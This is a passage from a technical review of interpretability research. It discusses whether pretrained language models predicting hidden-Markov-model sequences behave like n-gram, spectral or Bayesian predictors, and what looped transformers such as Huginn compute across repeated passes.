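In a more recent study, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a mathematical task that they were not trained for. The models had to predict the next symbol in a sequence from the earlier ones, where the sequence came from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. This task restores two advantages of the single-task networks, since the data come from a known distribution and the best possible prediction has a formula.

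Suppose a process has two hidden states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It emits "a" with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and otherwise emits "b". The best predictor keeps a belief, the probability of each state given the symbols so far. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), one "a" changes the belief to (0.8, 0.2). Allowing for a possible change of state gives (0.74, 0.26), and a second "a" gives about (0.92, 0.08). The next symbol is then "a" with probability 0.70. If the symbols had been "b" and then "a", the probability would be 0.54. A bigram predictor, which uses only the latest symbol, gives 0.64 in both cases.

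Dai, Gao and colleagues tested 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They used 75 settings, most with four hidden states that changed at random, and 4,096 sequences per setting. They compared the models with several kinds of algorithm:

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Best predictor | Updates a belief using the true probabilities |
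| Baum–Welch | Estimates the hidden model's probabilities by repeated passes over the sequence |
| Spectral | Builds a belief update from counts of single symbols, pairs and triples |
| Linear n-gram | Adds up separate contributions from the last n symbols |
| Non-linear n-gram | Treats each combination of the last n symbols as a separate case |

They compared two sets of predicted probabilities p and q using the Hellinger distance, √(½Σᵢ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), which is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when no symbol has nonzero probability in both.

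In most settings the models approached the best predictor as the sequence grew, although the OLMo models got worse on long sequences. No single algorithm matched the models in every setting and at every length. Dai, Gao and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch, the most obviously iterative candidate, because it predicted well from very short sequences while the language models improved gradually. That left the spectral method and the two kinds of n-gram. The researchers also proved that a transformer can implement each of these, but, as with the constructed weights for sparse recovery, this doesn't show which one a trained model uses.

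#### Reading and changing internal states

Dai, Gao and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They found the few directions in which each layer's vectors vary most, then fitted a linear map from these directions to the internal state of each candidate algorithm, such as its current belief. A good fit shows that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, they ran the model on one sequence and altered its vector at the last position so that the map would give the state for a different sequence. They then checked whether the model's prediction changed to suit the other sequence.

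They looked closely at two settings. In the harder one, hidden states change slowly and each symbol is an unreliable sign of the current state, so a good predictor has to combine many symbols. In the easier one, the latest symbol is almost enough to identify the hidden state.

- The best predictor's belief was readable from the earliest layers in the harder setting. But replacing the model's entire vector there had no effect on the prediction. A likely reason is that later layers gathered the information again from earlier positions, which the replacement left alone.
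- The bigram's prediction was readable in both settings. Changing it strongly affected the model's output in the easier setting and had almost no effect in the harder one.
- A linear n-gram using the last four symbols had the strongest effect in the harder setting. There, the model's outputs also came to match a linear n-gram's after 64 symbols, while the bigram and the spectral method still did worse than the model after 4,096.
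- In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable, but replacing the whole vector didn't change the prediction as expected at any layer.

These interventions are much better evidence than a comparison of outputs, and they show how misleading a readable quantity can be. But they don't identify the steps by which the model reaches its prediction. The n-gram "state" in these tests is the n-gram's prediction before it is rescaled into probabilities. Dai, Gao and colleagues also found that the late layers already represent the possible output symbols, so changing a prediction stored there should change the output, whatever algorithm produced that prediction.

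For the same reason, the results only partly support the study's conclusion that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". The evidence for a finite window is fairly good, but in the main tests the n-gram's weights came from ridge regression solved in closed form, without gradient descent. An appendix repeats the tests with weights from gradient descent, but the target is still the resulting prediction, not the sequence of updates. Researchers replaced the layers of the softmax networks trained on linear systems with an explicit formula, but nobody did this with Qwen's layers.

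Success would not have shown that layers are iterations either, because the belief update runs once per symbol in the sequence, not once per layer. The study's measurements across depth look more like a series of stages. The vectors in the early and middle layers resembled each other, and those in the late layers formed a separate group. The linear n-gram's weights were easiest to read in the early and late layers and hardest in the middle. A single estimate that improved at every layer would probably not produce this pattern, although the middle layers may spread the information over more directions than the map could use.

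In a side experiment, Dai, Gao and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences from a single hidden Markov model. The transformer's attention gathered roughly the last six symbols, and its output weights closely matched the linear n-gram that theory predicts. They could compare the weights directly because they knew the task and the relevant part of the network was a single matrix, but they had no such matrix to check in Qwen.

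### Looped transformers

An ordinary transformer has separate weights in every layer, but a looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights:

hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ)

This is an iteration by design, as in the original LISTA. What F computes is still an open question.

*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews looped language models. One of them, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of four layers, with separate layers before and after the loop. The block receives a representation of the prompt at every pass, much as each LISTA layer receives the measurements b. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, the same trained model scored 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32.

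Gains that shrink in this way are expected from a converging iteration, but the training procedure could also explain them. Huginn's training applied the loss only after the last pass but varied the number of passes at random, averaging about 32. Since many passes could be the last, training rewarded useful answers at many depths, as it did for the LISTA networks that Chen and colleagues trained one layer at a time.

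Running a model for more passes than it used in training is a harder test. Le and colleagues describe a model trained with 8 passes through a four-layer block, on problems of up to 12 reasoning steps. With extra passes, it solved some problems that needed more steps than any in training. This suggests that the block had learned something reusable, but it doesn't identify the update the block applies on each pass.

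#### What happens to the state

ISTA's iterates converge to a fixed point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports similar behavior in many looped language models, which repeat a block of layers instead of a single layer. These models converge to a constant cycle, in which the vectors change from layer to layer within the block, but each layer produces the same output on every pass. Models that didn't converge also failed when run for more passes than in training, although the evidence for this link is preliminary.

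The study also found that each pass through the loop has the same stages of processing as the full depth of a comparable ordinary model. This suggests that the loop repeats a sequence of different operations that an ordinary model performs once. That counts against treating each layer of an ordinary model as one iteration of a common update, though a single stage could still contain a few repeated steps.

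Other looped models never settle. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) summarises measurements of states that circle, drift or oscillate, especially on tokens that need more computation. Some states keep moving even after the difference between successive states has become small. Looped models with the same architecture, training objective and accuracy can develop different kinds of motion, so accuracy doesn't determine what the iteration does. It is unclear whether the motion helps the computation or only delays its end.

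Circling rules out plain gradient descent on a fixed objective as a description of the whole state, though one part of the state could still follow it while another part circles. Near a point where gradient descent settles, each step rescales the error separately along fixed perpendicular directions, as in the earlier two-step example, so the error can't rotate. Methods with momentum, such as FISTA, can make it rotate.

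#### Shared and separate weights

If the layers of an ordinary model all applied nearly the same update, giving them the same weights should reduce performance only slightly. Le and colleagues report mixed results. In one comparison, a 12-layer block applied twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for 24 separate layers trained on the same amount of text. But it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 compared with 7.40 (lower is better). A four-layer block applied six times scored 4.5 percentage points lower than the separate layers on the word problems.

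Separate weights thus help text prediction in a way that repeating a block doesn't fully replace. This doesn't necessarily mean that the layers run different algorithms, since the looped model has far fewer parameters and may simply store fewer facts. Researchers have also converted ordinary pretrained models into looped ones. Sharing the weights lowered performance, but small corrections specific to each pass could recover the loss. This is consistent with the layers having something in common without being interchangeable, although the converted models also received further training.

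#### Tests that remain

The strongest results on learned updates in looped transformers still come from simplified models. Le and colleagues cite a proof for a restricted looped model with linear attention and noiseless regression prompts. It shows that the weights with the lowest loss implement several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Under further assumptions, training finds such weights. The proof doesn't extend to practical softmax transformers.

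One proposed test is to compare a trained looped model's prediction after each pass with the corresponding step of preconditioned gradient descent. The proposal also includes varying the covariance of the inputs to see whether the learned rule still applies, and comparing linear with softmax attention. Researchers have done parts of this on small networks, including the recurrent linear-attention network that von Oswald and colleagues matched to GD++, but it remains a proposal for looped language models.

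Matching predictions wouldn't be enough to identify the update rule, so such a test should also change the state between passes. Because the passes share weights, a researcher could start the block from many different states and fit one rule to all the passes. In an ordinary model, the researcher would have to fit a separate rule to each layer, then test whether it had anything in common with the next layer's rule.
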